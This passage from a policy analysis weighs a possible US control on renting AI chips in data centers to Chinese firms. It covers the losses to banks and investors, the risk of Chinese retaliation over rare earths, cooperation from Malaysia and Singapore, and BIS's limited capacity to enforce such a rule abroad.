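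Banks that lend to Southeast Asian data centers share the risk. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans for these data centers since 2023, with 31 percent from the region's own banks, 19 percent from European banks and 12 percent from Chinese banks. Chinese banks may have more at stake than their 12 percent share suggests, because they also pledged $18.9 billion toward a loan to ByteDance that reportedly finances data centers in the region. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and may have to sell them for less.

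A direct control with the same threshold would add little to these losses, since the large rentals already need a license for their chips. Its new costs would fall mainly on providers with data centers in the United States, which could no longer replace lost foreign business by renting those data centers to Chinese customers. The Tencent deals suggest how much money is involved. Tencent agreed to pay $80,000 per B200 in Japan, and at that price 100,000 chips would bring in $8 billion, although the length and terms of the Oracle lease may differ. If BIS set a much lower threshold, providers would also have to pay to identify the customers behind many small accounts that pose little risk.

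A direct control could also harm companies outside the cloud business if China retaliated. When the United States extended export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, according to Noah Tan, so another round of restrictions could hurt American carmakers and defense contractors. Garcia Herrero notes that the current truce runs out on January 10, 2027. President Trump suggested the Commerce Department may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

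### Host countries and allies

Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with either the United States or China. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35 percent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor across the economy, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore invested around RM38 billion each.

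The Malaysian government has cooperated so far. Its trade minister told operators to comply with the November rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, the trade ministry had operators notified that they should not host them, lease them space or provide them services. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박, 2026) reports that Malaysia was also considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of powerful chips. Such a law could give Malaysian officials access to customer records that BIS can't easily demand.

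Singapore's known enforcement work is narrower. Its government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. Lying to customs is an offense regardless of US policy on cloud computing, so Singapore's cooperation against false declarations does not mean that it would punish a provider for openly renting computing power to a Beijing company.

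Most allies also lack laws for this. CSET found in 2023 that no other country had an equivalent of the US-person controls. The EU's ban on supplying computing to Russia is a sanctions measure that does not apply to China. US jurisdiction over the chips partly makes up for this, because BIS can require a license in Japan or Finland without new laws there. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are under review and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland may be affected. But BIS would need local help to inspect a site or obtain documents from an unwilling provider, and a government that considers the customer harmless might not give it.

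The risk of losing goodwill is greater if the control covers many small rentals. A government may accept US restrictions on clusters large enough to train leading models, but object if a local provider needs American permission to rent out a few servers. Noah Tan warns that countries annoyed by such demands could turn to Chinese chips, but these are in short supply, so switching is not yet easy.

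### Whether BIS could enforce it

BIS had eight export control officers abroad in 2025. 정 reports that it planned to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later, if Congress approves the money. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers. Even 65 officers could visit only a fraction of the world's large sites, and they also have to check shipments of machine tools, aircraft parts and other controlled goods. Noah Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that hardware controls alone already strain BIS's resources.

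The Megaspeed case shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and carried out on-site checks with Singapore police the next month. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026. More officers would not have prevented the delays Rhodium describes. It cites reports that the department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that it had stalled the listing for months despite pressure from the Treasury secretary.

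Nvidia can act faster than BIS because it decides who gets the next shipment. According to Downing, Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia then told suppliers to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. But a private quota is a poor substitute for a license. A data center with 10,000 H100s that reserved 51 percent for other customers could still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the limit in the November rule. Nvidia would also have to refuse sales that it profits from.

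A direct control would be much easier to enforce in the United States than abroad. BIS can demand records from a provider in Virginia, send agents without a foreign government's permission, and fine a company whose assets American courts can reach. The provider might still mistake a shell company for an ordinary customer, but BIS could obtain the contract, billing records and login history.
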